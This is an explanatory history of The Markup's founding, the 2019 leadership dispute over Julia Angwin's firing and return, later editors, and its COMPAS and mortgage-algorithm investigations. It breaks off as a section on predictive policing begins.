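# The Markup's leadership, from the 2019 founding dispute to the CalMatters merger

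## The founders and their plan for The Markup, 2018 to early 2019

The Markup is a nonprofit newsroom that investigates how algorithms, AI systems and other technology affect people, and publishes the data and methods behind its findings. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation covering California, acquired it in April 2024 and still owns it. The Markup's *Team* page lists Neil Chase, CalMatters' chief executive, first.

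Three people founded The Markup in 2018: Julia Angwin, an investigative reporter; Jeff Larson, a data journalist; and Sue Gardner, who had run the foundation behind Wikipedia. Angwin and Larson came from ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom in New York. There they specialized in algorithmic accountability reporting, which tests what an automated system does to people, usually by collecting its outputs and comparing groups. They wanted a newsroom devoted to it. When they explained the idea to donors and other journalists, they repeatedly cited a study they had worked on in 2016, of a score that American courts use to predict crime.

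### "Machine Bias" and the COMPAS score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Northpointe kept the calculation secret, so nobody outside the company could check the formula for bias. Reporters could still collect the scores and check what later happened to the people scored, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* did for Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

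A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters filed a public records request with the sheriff's office and received scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. The matching had an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases. The reporters counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, the same window that Northpointe's own guide used, but excluded traffic tickets and missed court dates. After dropping people they could not follow for two years, they had 7,214 defendants.

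COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and 61% of the people with those scores did.

The study became famous for its finding about the software's mistakes. Among defendants who went two years without a new arrest, the software had flagged 44.85% of Black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants. These shares are the false positive rates. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants, since 48% of white reoffenders had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. In a regression that controlled for prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

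Northpointe rejected all of this. Its *Response to ProPublica* objected to the regression models and argued that the error rates didn't account for Black and white defendants in the data reoffending at different rates. Northpointe maintained that, with the correct statistics, the score was equally accurate for both groups. Its argument rests on the share of flagged defendants who went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own tables, that share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so by that standard a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

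Both statements are true of the same people. Scaling ProPublica's counts down to 100 defendants in each group makes it easier to see how:

| Out of 100 defendants | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, low score | 27 | 46 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 22 | 14 |
| New arrest, flagged | 37 | 21 |
| New arrest, low score | 14 | 19 |

ProPublica divided the number of wrong flags by the number of defendants without a new arrest, which gives 22 out of 49 Black defendants (45%) and 14 out of 60 white defendants (23%). Northpointe's measure divides the correct flags by all the flags, which gives 37 out of 59 for Black defendants (63%) and 21 out of 35 for white defendants (60%, or 59% before rounding to whole people). The two measures give different results because 51 of the 100 Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with about 40 of the 100 white defendants.

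An invented case isolates the effect. Suppose a score flags 60% of reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of its flags are correct in each. In a group where 50 out of 100 people reoffend, it flags 30 of them correctly and another 20 people wrongly, so its false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In a group where 40 reoffend, it flags 24 correctly and 16 wrongly, and the rate is 16 out of 60, or 27%. Nothing about the score's accuracy differs between the groups except what follows from the reoffending rates. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *S* the share of reoffenders with a flag, and *V* the share of flags that are correct, then

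false positive rate = *S* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V*

If *S* and *V* are equal in both groups and some flags are wrong, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false positive rate. The gap in Broward County was wider than in the invented case because *S* also differed. The software flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white ones.

A court can't use arithmetic to decide which measure it ought to care about. Northpointe had a good answer to the claim that a flag was less reliable for Black defendants, but that answer did not help Black defendants who were flagged and not later arrested. Among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Both sides also relied on arrest data, and if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the table does not show the true reoffending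 rates.

ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling the data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year data set contained too large a share of reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affects the share of flags that were correct, so the 63% and 59% are unreliable. It has little effect on the false positive rates, because those depend only on people who did not reoffend. The central finding therefore still held, and an outsider could check it because ProPublica had posted its data and calculations online.

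### Three founders and their first roles

Angwin had been building teams of this kind for years. She spent 13 years at The Wall Street Journal, where she was on the team that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2003 for coverage of corporate corruption. Nieman Lab's *Former ProPublica journalists are launching a newsroom* (2018) recounts that in 2010 she set up a group there that paired programmers with journalists and produced "What They Know", a series on the surveillance economy. She moved to ProPublica in 2014 and built a similar team. Larson had worked at ProPublica for over ten years as a web developer and data scientist, and did the programming for much of Angwin's work. Besides the COMPAS study, the two had shown that Facebook let advertisers exclude people of certain races from housing ads, and that car insurers charged more in minority neighbourhoods than in white neighbourhoods with similar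 risk.

Gardner's experience was in running organisations. She had headed the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's website, and from 2007 to 2014 she led the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia. Its annual revenue grew from $1.5 million to $76 million during those years, according to the launch announcement of 23 September 2018 (The Markup, 2018). The announcement also lists the titles the founders initially held. Angwin was editor-in-chief, in charge of what the newsroom reports and publishes, Larson was managing editor, and Gardner was executive director. Other accounts call Gardner the chief executive, which was the same job.

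It is not quite clear when Gardner joined. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *Here’s what happened inside The Markup*, from April 2019, says she joined "last February", which should mean February 2018. But Angwin and Larson did not announce that they were leaving ProPublica until April 2018, and the early reports name only those two. Angwin later wrote that she was already meeting donors when she recruited Gardner, and has also said she did not try to raise money while still at ProPublica. Together, these statements suggest that Gardner joined in the spring or summer of 2018.

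### What they planned to do differently

The split from ProPublica seems to have been friendly. Angwin told Christine Schmidt, in *Watch out, algorithms* (2018), that her team there had been herself, Larson, a half-time programmer and an occasional researcher. She wanted a newsroom of 20, which would have been a large commitment for ProPublica. After discussing whether to build it in-house, everyone agreed she should leave.

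Angwin objected to the order in which most newsrooms work. In her account, a reporter does the interviews, forms a view from anecdotes, and only then asks the data desk for numbers that fit. If the numbers contradict that view, there is a fight, but more often there are no numbers. She wanted someone with technical and statistical skills on each investigation from the first day. She also wanted each investigation to loosely follow the scientific method by stating a hypothesis, collecting evidence for and against it, and publishing the limits of the evidence with the result. In an interview that Talking Biz News excerpted, she described a staff of half programmers and half journalists.

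The Markup needed this expensive staffing because it planned to produce its own data. Angwin contrasted this with FiveThirtyEight, a statistics-focused news site that was very good at analysing polls and baseball records but relied on others to compile them. Nobody had compiled similar data for most of the questions that interested her, and Facebook, for example, had little reason to release what it knew about its role in elections. The COMPAS study had shown that reporters could compile such data themselves, through records requests and a great deal of downloading and matching. Nieman Lab later listed public records requests and web scraping (using software to copy information from websites in bulk) among the newsroom's main tools. The founders also planned to build tools for the public, modelled on ProPublica's Facebook Political Ad Collector.

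Angwin named two broad subjects for The Markup in an email to CNN, which Roush reproduced in *ProPublica reporters to start newsroom focused on tech investigations*. They were the big technology platforms and the effect of technology on other parts of life, such as criminal justice and insurance pricing. Larson gave a more concrete list in the Brown Institute's *Jeff Larson introduces The Markup*: the news people see, elections, how people get jobs, what they pay for things, and who goes to prison.

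In a 2018 newsletter interview titled *The Markup*, Larson also said the site would publish about one investigation a month and smaller explanatory stories every day. It would carry little breaking news, since other outlets were better at that. Angwin did not expect much traffic to the site in its first five years. Other publications would be free to reprint the stories, and large outlets would partner on the big investigations, as they did with ProPublica.

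### Money and control

Angwin and Larson left their jobs without funding. Their first money came from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a research effort and philanthropic fund that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran jointly. The initiative's *AI Initiative Incubates The Markup, a New Investigative Journalism Venture* puts the seed grant at $750,000. In September 2018, the founders announced a $20 million gift from Craig Newmark, who started the classified-advertising site craigslist. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation gave $2 million, and the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the AI initiative jointly gave another $1 million (Roush, 2019, *Angwin forced out as editor of The Markup*).

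Those sums add up to $23 million. The New York Times later put the total at more than $23 million, in text preserved by the change-tracking site News Sniffer. That would fit if the seed grant was separate from the joint $1 million, but the grant may have been part of that sum. Either way, one donor had supplied well over four-fifths of the money.

Angwin estimated that the money would last about four years, or a little under $6 million a year. She ruled out advertising, corporate money and government money. Gardner's job was to find out what would pay for the fifth year. She intended to repeat her approach at Wikimedia, where she had spent two years trying large gifts, foundation grants, small donations and earned income before settling on many small donors. She expected this to be harder for The Markup. Investigative journalism costs a lot and few people read it, so she wanted to test whether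 the public, including people who never opened the site, would support it as a public good.

The Markup was not yet an independent institution. Its fiscal sponsor, NEO Philanthropy, was a US public charity that legally housed the project and held its donations, a service it offers to many groups. The Markup had no independent board, and as late as August 2019, The Markup (2019) was still promising to establish one soon. Gardner, as chief executive, ranked above both editors. The staff worked "at will", which in American employment law means that an employer can generally dismiss them at any time without having to show cause. This applied to Angwin too, because she had no signed employment contract.

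Angwin's account of how Gardner became chief executive dates from after the two had fallen out. In an interview excerpted by Roush (2019) in *Angwin*, she said that she had recruited Gardner as a business partner without discussing roles. She said that a couple of weeks before Newmark's gift was due to close, Gardner threatened to leave unless she became chief executive and Angwin's boss, and that she gave way for fear of losing the money. Angwin also wrote, in a letter to Newmark that appears in CJR's *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019), that Gardner had promised her a contract protecting her position as editor. In a long interview with CJR that week, Gardner gave no competing account of how she became chief executive, but she did dispute who had held up the contract.

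The site was due to launch in early 2019. The launch announcement promised two dozen journalists in the New York office, and *New Markup editor Larson* (Roush, 2019) quotes a later post in which Larson confirmed that the founders had expected an editorial staff of 24 by then. Three former ProPublica colleagues, Lauren Kirchner, Surya Mattu and Madeleine Varner, were among the first to join. By April 2019 Angwin's team numbered seven, The Markup had published no investigations, and the staff were working towards a July launch. The site opened in February 2020. By April the founders disagreed about why they were so far behind and about much else, including hiring, contracts and the newsroom's mission.

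## The firing of Julia Angwin and her return, April to August 2019

On 29 March 2019, Gardner asked Angwin to give up the editorship and become an opinion columnist. Angwin refused. The two had been getting on badly for months. In January, Angwin had asked Gardner to communicate with her only by email, according to notes that Gardner had kept since joining the company and shared with CJR. Gardner and Larson said they had tried to persuade Angwin to change roles, as co-founders of two other news start-ups, Vox and The Intercept, had done.

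On Monday 22 April, Angwin wrote to Newmark, The Markup's main donor, in a letter that CJR later printed in full. She said that Gardner wanted to turn the newsroom towards "advocacy against the tech companies" and was trying to remove her for objecting. She asked Newmark to intervene and said she would also go to the board of NEO Philanthropy, The Markup's fiscal sponsor. All seven editorial employees sent Newmark a letter supporting her. That evening Gardner fired Angwin by email, writing that she had "lost confidence in your ability to serve as Editor in Chief". Larson replaced her.

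Angwin had described the attempt to remove her as retaliation. Larson told The New York Times that discussions about her role had gone on for some time and that the decision "was not abrupt". The dates partly support him. Gardner had asked Angwin to step down more than three weeks before the letter to Newmark, so the letter can't have been the original reason. But Angwin complained that Gardner was punishing her for months of earlier objections, and the dates don't rule that out.

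On Tuesday, Gardner and Larson held an all-staff meeting. One attendee told CNN Business that the editorial staff were overwhelmingly upset. Five of the seven then announced their resignations on Twitter: Jon Keegan, Lauren Kirchner, Adrianne Jeffries, Leon Yin and Surya Mattu. The other two, Madeleine Varner and Xavier Harding, had also signed a public statement of "complete confidence" in Angwin. She replied to several of the resignations by tweeting that her colleagues couldn't afford to quit. Keegan later denied that she had lobbied anyone to resign.

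Angwin also had support from outside The Markup. An open letter on Medium, which Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2019) lists under the name of Amie Stepanovich, argued that The Markup should not launch without her and asked the funders to investigate. More than 145 journalists and researchers had signed it by 25 April. Few of them can have seen how the company worked from the inside, so their signatures are better evidence of Angwin's reputation than of what had gone wrong.

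Newmark at first declined to take a side. "Ethically I am obliged to keep my mouth shut," he said in Axios' *Behind-the-scenes turmoil at Big Tech watchdog site The Markup*. A day later, on 24 April, he and five other funders (the Ford, Knight and MacArthur foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative) announced that they would reassess their support. In their statement, quoted by TheWrap (2019), they said they remained committed to the mission, which they described as data-driven journalism on the ethics and impact of technology. They did not ask for Angwin's return or endorse her account. The Markup replied that it respected their need to review the situation and was still hiring.

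On 26 April Peter Sterne, who had written CJR's first article on the firing, tweeted that The Markup was working with a professional communications firm and that Gardner had disputed each of Angwin's claims on the record. Packt Hub (2019) reproduced the tweet.

### The argument over advocacy

Most of the evidence about the months before the firing comes from the three founders. Gardner's notes are useful because she wrote them at the time, but they describe a colleague she was falling out with. CJR, which did the most detailed reporting, was connected to the story through Newmark, who funded the magazine and sat on its board of overseers, as it disclosed in both articles. It still gave Gardner her first in-depth interview and set out her case at length.

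Angwin's main accusation was that Gardner had argued for The Markup to be a "cause" rather than a "publication". She told Newmark that Gardner had removed any reference to investigative journalism from the "Editorial Value Proposition", presumably a statement of what the site would offer its readers. In her view, this broke a promise to the donors and would leave The Markup open to legal challenges. She did not explain the legal risk, but it was probably libel. A large company that sues an American publisher for libel usually has to prove that the publisher knew a story was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. Evidence that the newsroom had set out to attack the company would help prove this.

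Gardner told the Times that The Markup was "pure and simple, a news outlet" and that its purpose hadn't changed. Larson denied on Medium that they intended anything other than "a rigorous, fact-checked news outlet" (quoted in Mediagazer, 2019). Both pointed to the September 2018 launch announcement, in which Larson had promised that The Markup would "raise the cost of bad behavior, and spur reforms".

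This was a good point. Angwin was quoted in the same announcement, so she presumably knew about the wording, and the hope that the journalism would lead to reform clearly predated 2019. But many investigative newsrooms hope for reform and still base what they publish on the evidence. Larson's sentence is compatible with that, and it can't show whether Gardner privately proposed going further.

No document or independent witness has confirmed the "cause" remark. In their public statement, the seven editorial employees did not accuse Gardner of pushing to change the mission, though they might have been expected to know if she had. They wrote that the mission was clear to everyone in the newsroom, and otherwise defended Angwin as a manager and editor.

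Angwin was more tentative a few days after the firing. She told CJR that she didn't know where the founders would have ended up on "this advocacy or neutrality question" and that they might have compromised, although Gardner was "pushing really hard". It sounds as if the founders were still arguing about direction and Gardner had not yet changed it. Larson also complained in a Medium post that the newsroom still had no editorial value proposition in April, so the document Angwin objected to was probably a draft.

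Angwin said that Gardner asked job candidates for their "take" on technology companies and gave higher ratings to those who were more negative. Gardner showed CJR the candidate spreadsheet, which she said ranked people on many criteria, including work history and experience. She said she wanted to know how candidates felt about the industry but did not favour those who were hostile to it. She said she asked because much technology reporting is "puffery" rewritten from press releases, and good journalists are sceptical.

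Both sides agree that the spreadsheet existed and that candidates' attitudes to the industry were part of the assessment, but they disagree about what earned a high score. If Gardner was trying to screen out uncritical reporters, a candidate who praised Facebook would presumably have done badly, and the ratings could have looked much as Angwin described them. Without the scores and the candidates' answers, it is hard to tell whether the ratings favoured sceptics of the industry or opponents of it. CJR reported Gardner's description of the criteria but did not say which answers scored well.

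In a smaller dispute, Angwin wrote that Gardner had urged her to run headlines like "Facebook is a dumpster fire." Gardner told CJR that the phrase came up in a broader discussion about being direct in headlines. The Markup had not published anything, so the headline never ran, and only the people in the discussion can know how seriously Gardner meant it.

### The argument over Angwin's management

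Gardner told CNN Business that the firing was "a personnel matter about leadership and management". She and Larson most often complained that Angwin had let the project fall behind. Gardner said Angwin was supposed to have hired seven people by December 2018 but had hired three. Larson wrote, in the post that Roush excerpted, that even in April the newsroom had no stories "banked" (finished and ready to run), no defined areas of coverage, and no process for accepting and developing articles.

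The staff, however, wrote in their statement that Angwin had "kept us on track for launch" and that reporting was under way. Keegan told CJR that Larson's description "did not jibe with our experience", and another former employee, who asked not to be named, was very surprised by the idea that Angwin had missed deadlines.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The staff were talking about a July launch, already several months later than the founders had promised. A newsroom can also have plenty of reporting in progress and no finished stories. The project was clearly delayed, since in April the team was less than a third of its planned size.

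Whether Angwin caused it is harder to say. Hiring journalists was largely her responsibility, and Gardner also complained that she passed on to Larson the parts of the job that didn't interest her, such as decisions about design, technology, distribution and revenue. But by Gardner's own account, the founders were spending whole days arguing, which must have slowed everyone down. When Angwin returned in August 2019, she and her new colleagues expected to start publishing by the end of the year. They started about two months late, but by then The Markup had a newsroom of 19, according to Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who’s watching big tech?* (2020), so Angwin was evidently able to build one.

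The founders contradicted each other more directly about management training. Gardner offered Angwin books and blog posts and proposed a coach. Larson said he read the books and took more than a dozen coaching sessions, while Angwin "refused" and did not want any feedback. Angwin told CJR that she had read several of the books and had started corresponding with a coach in December. If she did, Larson overstated her refusal, though corresponding with a coach is much less than a dozen sessions. Her emails with the coach could settle the point, but neither side published any.

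Gardner was also alarmed that Angwin did not agree to formal performance reviews for herself and her team. Angwin said she had never refused them, and their conflicting accounts are the only evidence. Gardner also complained about Angwin's lack of enthusiasm for meetings and for a team-building exercise that used the Myers-Briggs personality test. Angwin admitted that meetings were "not my favorite thing" and that she had room to improve as a manager. She also said that Gardner had never given her constructive feedback, only a list of failures.

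It is undisputed that travel kept Angwin out of the office for almost a month of the company's first year. Gardner said the trips were mostly for conferences that got in the way of more pressing work, while Angwin regarded "evangelism" for The Markup as a key part of her role. A month away is a lot for an editor who is behind on hiring, but less clearly excessive for the best-known founder of an organisation that had no publication yet and needed to attract donors and staff.

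The employees' testimony is good evidence of how Angwin treated her staff. All seven vouched for her management, five resigned, and the unnamed former employee said she was decisive but willing to reconsider her beliefs. The employees were less well placed to judge how she worked with Gardner and Larson, the subject of most of the complaints.

### The contract and the three years' salary

Angwin complained to Newmark that Gardner had never signed the promised contract protecting Angwin's position as editor. Gardner said that she had offered a contract and offered to pay for a lawyer to help Angwin negotiate it, but that Angwin didn't pursue it until near the end. Angwin said that she began working on it in January and that a disagreement over her job description then delayed it.

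The two accounts agree more than the founders' tone suggested. January was about three months before the firing, so "near the end" is roughly accurate. Both women also said their negotiation never produced an agreement. It is unclear whether Gardner obstructed it, as Angwin believed, or the two simply could not agree on what an editor-in-chief should do.

According to Gardner, Angwin asked for three years' salary if The Markup dismissed her for any reason, a demand Gardner called "ludicrous". CJR's article includes no response from Angwin on this point, and neither side released the draft. If Gardner described it accurately, the clause would have been very generous, since "any reason" would normally include misconduct, and charitable donations would have funded the payment. It would also have made it much harder for Gardner to dismiss Angwin, which was what Angwin wanted from a contract.

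### How Angwin came back

After the firing, The Markup had two editorial employees, and its funders might withdraw. Larson said he had several hires in progress and hoped to avoid a delay. Angwin told CJR that she might start a new venture or find a way to put The Markup back together.

On Friday 24 May, Newmark tweeted that Gardner and Larson were "no longer with the Markup" and that he hoped there would soon be an announcement about its future. The same day, Suzanne Vranica of The Wall Street Journal reported that he was looking to bring Angwin back (excerpted in Roush, 2019, *Angwin in talks to return to The Markup*). Gardner and Larson declined to comment, and Angwin referred questions to Newmark.

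No one gave a public reason for the two departures, and it is unclear whether Gardner and Larson resigned or were removed. MediaPost's *Tech News Startup The Markup Reboots With Return Of EIC Julia Angwin* reported that Gardner had "stepped down". The people involved did not explain how they negotiated Angwin's return. The funders could have forced a change, because The Markup had no independent board that could overrule them and no other large source of money. A donor, not The Markup, also announced the departures. The funders' review therefore probably led to the change, but none of them published its findings, so their decision can't be read as a verdict on the spreadsheet, the missed deadlines or anything else in dispute.

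Angwin's team kept working in the meantime. Nieman Lab later reported that they spent much of the time in her living room, and she called the experience "an excellent team-building exercise".

On 6 August, The Markup (2019) announced that Angwin was editor-in-chief again. All seven members of her April team were on the staff list. Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer, joined as president. She had been vice president and associate general counsel at BuzzFeed, where she led the successful defence of lawsuits over its publication of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Donald Trump's ties to Russia. Evelyn Larrubia, a former Los Angeles Times journalist and most recently executive editor of the public radio programme Marketplace, became managing editor for investigations. The announcement credited Angwin with founding The Markup and did not mention Gardner or Larson.

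The August list of supporters named every funder from the April statement except the Knight Foundation, five of the six. The list was introduced with "including", so the omission doesn't prove that Knight had withdrawn. Angwin said, "Honestly, we need to prove we're back and get people comfortable with us" (Thompson, 2019, *The Markup rehires Angwin as editor*).

The most important change was that Syed would not be Angwin's boss, as Gardner had been when she was chief executive. Syed and Angwin would each report directly to an independent board, so neither could fire the other. This gave Angwin much of the protection she had sought in a contract, at least against the person running the business side. It also meant that if the two leaders fell out, only the board could decide between them.

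That board did not yet exist in August 2019. The Markup (2020) announced its seven directors on 19 February 2020, six days before the site opened. The chair was David Boardman, dean of the Klein College of Media and Communication at Temple University and a former executive editor of The Seattle Times, which won four Pulitzer Prizes under him. The other directors included Stuart Karle, a former general counsel of The Wall Street Journal, and Nicole Wong, who had been a senior lawyer at Google and Twitter before working in the Obama administration.

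Another director, Jason Yurasek, was general counsel, an officer and a director of Craig Newmark Philanthropies. His vote, one of seven, gave a representative of The Markup's largest donor a formal say in whether Angwin and Syed kept their jobs, though it did not give Newmark control of the organization. In the spring of 2019, Newmark's influence had come entirely from his money.

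## Leaders and investigations, 2020 to early 2024

The Markup opened on 25 February 2020 with an investigation of the insurer Allstate, published jointly with Consumer Reports. Allstate had an algorithm for adjusting Maryland customers' car insurance prices. The reporters found that, despite its apparent complexity, it mainly picked out big spenders who would tolerate larger increases. A methodology article of more than 5,000 words, labeled "Show Your Work", ran beside the story. According to Nieman Lab, the reporters had sent Allstate their analysis and code in November 2019, and the company raised no specific objection to the statistics.

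Angwin called this step "adversarial review". In her farewell letter (The Markup, 2023), she wrote that nobody has a stronger incentive to find mistakes than the subject of an investigation. She showed subjects the data and code but never the article.

The site also promised not to track its readers. This ruled out nearly all digital advertising, and the staff spent five weeks and rejected eight email services before finding a company that would send a newsletter without tracking. Syed admitted in her opening letter that the promise would also keep The Markup from knowing whether people liked its work.

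### Changes at the top

Syed was president at the launch, and by April 2022 she was president and chief executive. The exact date of the change is unclear. Her résumé, DirectWomen's *Nabiha Syed* (2024), lists her as chief executive from 2020, but The Markup was still calling her president in February 2020, so she probably took the second title later that year or the résumé is simplified.

The résumé also says that the "primary investor", presumably Newmark, promoted her from general counsel after the founders fell out.

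On 13 April 2022, The Markup (2022) announced that Angwin was stepping down as editor-in-chief to become editor-at-large and an adviser to the board. She would concentrate on writing and speaking. Stephen Adler, who had run the Reuters newsroom of more than 2,500 journalists for a decade, replaced her as interim editor-in-chief.

The announcement gave no reason for the change. Neither did Syed's letter to supporters eight days later, in which she praised Angwin as "a true visionary", or Angwin's farewell letter the following year. The choice of an interim editor suggests that the board had no permanent successor ready, but that could have been the case whether there was a sudden disagreement or Angwin was tired of managing. In 2019 Angwin had refused to give up the editorship for a columnist's job. Her new role was similar, though this time she publicly welcomed her replacement.

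Sisi Wei became the permanent editor-in-chief on 22 August 2022. She had been an assistant managing editor at ProPublica, where she overlapped with Angwin and Larson, and then co-director of OpenNews, a network of journalists and programmers. Syed and the board led the search, according to The Markup (2022). As chief executive, Syed therefore had a large part in choosing the editor, even though the 2019 arrangement had made their posts equal.

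Angwin left altogether in February 2023, "to pursue other projects". She became a contributing opinion writer for The New York Times, as she told readers in *An update from Julia Angwin*. After she left, none of the three founders worked at The Markup.

### A new mission

Under Angwin, The Markup described itself as a newsroom that "investigates how powerful institutions are using technology to change our society". Under Wei, the description became "Challenging technology to serve the public good". ISOJ's conference biography, *Sisi Wei*, credits her with leading the change.

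The second statement describes an aim, unlike the first, which describes an activity. It is therefore closer to the language Angwin objected to in 2019, when she accused Gardner of wanting a "cause". But a newsroom can have an aim and still test its claims, and The Markup kept publishing its data and methods.

Wei's explanation was more about readers than advocacy. She told Hanaa' Tameez, in *A bigger focus on the human impact of technology* (2022), that The Markup had proved it could tell important stories "especially for lawmakers and regulators". She wanted to put equal effort into telling people how a technology affected them and what they could do about it. She also wanted to reach people who were affected by what The Markup exposed but didn't read it. And she wanted to cover obscure companies, such as sellers of children's location data, as well as the biggest ones.

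One result was the story recipe, which gives a local newsroom the instructions and data to repeat a Markup investigation in its own area. A national study of mortgage denials, for example, contains figures for individual cities that a reporter in New York has no time to pursue. A local paper can look up its own city, check the numbers, and interview the lenders and applicants there. The Markup also published research guides for the public and ran workshops.

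Two of the newsroom's best-known projects predated Wei and collected evidence continuously. Citizen Browser paid a panel of more than 1,000 people to share what Facebook showed them. Reporters used this data to establish that Facebook had not kept its promise to stop recommending political groups, though people willing to share their feeds may differ from other users. Blacklight, which Surya Mattu built, scans any website for trackers. ProPublica used it to show that online pharmacies selling abortion pills were sharing sensitive data with Google.

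### Mortgage approvals, August 2021

American lenders deny Black applicants mortgages far more often than white applicants. For years the industry said that public data left out the facts that would explain the gap: how much debt applicants had, how much of the home's value they wanted to borrow, and their credit scores. The government began releasing the first two in 2019, and The Markup tested whether accounting for them eliminated the gap.

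Martinez (2021), in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, started with more than 17 million applications that lenders had reported for 2019. He kept only applications for conventional loans, which the government does not insure, from people buying a home to live in. He then limited these to applications that ended in a loan or a denial, which left 2.4 million. He used logistic regression to estimate how race was related to denial among applicants who were alike on the other variables in the model, including income, debt, loan amount and property value.

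In the model, Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be denied as similar white applicants, Native American applicants 1.7 times, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants 1.5 times and Latino applicants 1.4 times. Debt mattered much more than race. Applicants whose debt payments took at least half their income were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy debt-to-income ratios.

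These figures are odds ratios, so "times as likely" is slightly loose. If lenders deny 5 out of 100 white applicants, the odds of denial are 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 9 to 95, or about 8.7 denials per 100, which is 1.7 times as many. The odds ratio and the ratio of denial rates are close here because denials are rare. Among applicants with a 50% chance of denial, the same odds ratio would mean a 64% chance, or about 1.3 times as many denials.

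The Markup also ran the model on separate cities and lenders. It found disparities of at least 50% in 89 metropolitan areas, including one of 150% for Black applicants in Chicago. Seven large lenders stood out, including the mortgage companies of the three biggest homebuilders. All seven said they followed the law. Fairway said its own analysis, which controlled for credit, found no significant disparities.

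The industry's main objection was that the analysis still lacked credit scores. The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) called the analysis flawed and accused The Markup of "pre-determined conclusions". The Markup's *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage Approval Algorithms* (2021) replied that the industry had itself lobbied to keep the scores out of the public data. This explains why the scores were missing, but not what Martinez would have found if he had been able to include them.

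The story also cited an analysis by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has applicants' credit scores. Lenders turned down Black applicants at 1.5 to 2.2 times the rate for white applicants with the same scores. This was useful evidence, but the bureau's chart controlled only for the score. Martinez could control for debt but didn't have the scores, so applicants who looked equal in either analysis could still differ in risk because of the factor it left out.

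Researchers at a federal bank regulator later put the two together. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used confidential data on 4.1 million standard home-purchase applications from 2018 and 2019. They measured the gap in denial rates in percentage points, first without controls, then among applicants with similar credit scores, debt ratios and loan-to-value ratios, and finally among similar applicants at the same lender:

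| Group, compared with white applicants | The Markup: increase in odds | Raw gap, in points | Gap with credit controls | Gap at the same lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 80% | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Latino | 40% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Asian | 50% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Native American | 70% | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

(The Markup's Asian figure includes Pacific Islanders.) Lenders denied 5.3% of white applicants in this sample, so a gap of 2.7 points means Black applicants were still about 50% more likely to be denied than white applicants. Latino applicants were about 30% more likely. The columns can't be subtracted because the samples and models differ, but the missing scores probably made The Markup's estimates too high without creating the disparity.

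It is harder to say how much of the remainder is discrimination, and Lewis-Faupel and Tenev did not try to measure it. But they calculated that another missing factor as closely tied to race and denial as the credit score could not account for the approval gaps.

Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo were more sceptical in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2021). They examined nearly 9 million applications, including refinancing and government-backed loans. Their data included credit scores and the recommendations of the automated underwriting software that most lenders use. Much of that software comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy about half of American mortgages. After all controls, the Black-white gap in denial rates fell to about 2 percentage points, against a white denial rate of 8%.

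The economists also found that the lenders with the most unexplained denials of white applicants had the widest racial gaps. This suggests that some lenders are strict about things the data don't record, such as savings, and that this affects minority applicants more. Bhutta and colleagues therefore treated the remaining 1 to 2 points as an upper limit on discrimination in approvals. The Journal of Finance published the paper in 2025.

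I think the disagreement is partly about what counts as bias.

The Federal Reserve study compares applicants who received the same recommendation from the software, so it excludes any disparity the software produces. The Markup's headline, however, was about the software. The software can't use race or neighbourhood, but it does use savings, and the typical white family has eight times the wealth of the typical Black family. Black and Hispanic applicants were less likely to get a recommendation for approval. Martinez could not show this, because the government also strips the software's decisions from the public data. His regression measured lenders' final decisions, so the headline claimed more than he had shown.

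Officials responded quickly to the story. In October 2021 three federal agencies cited it when they announced a plan to combat mortgage discrimination. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, warned lenders that they "cannot rely on the algorithms and approval formulas they've been using", as The Markup's *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage Lending Industry* (2021) reported. A few weeks after The Markup began asking questions, Fannie Mae announced that its software would start counting on-time rent payments, but it did not say what had prompted the change.

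### Predictive policing, December 2021 and October 2023

PredPol sold police departments software that predicted where crimes would happen. The software used the type, place and time of past reported crimes to mark boxes of about 500 by 500 feet for officers to patrol. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

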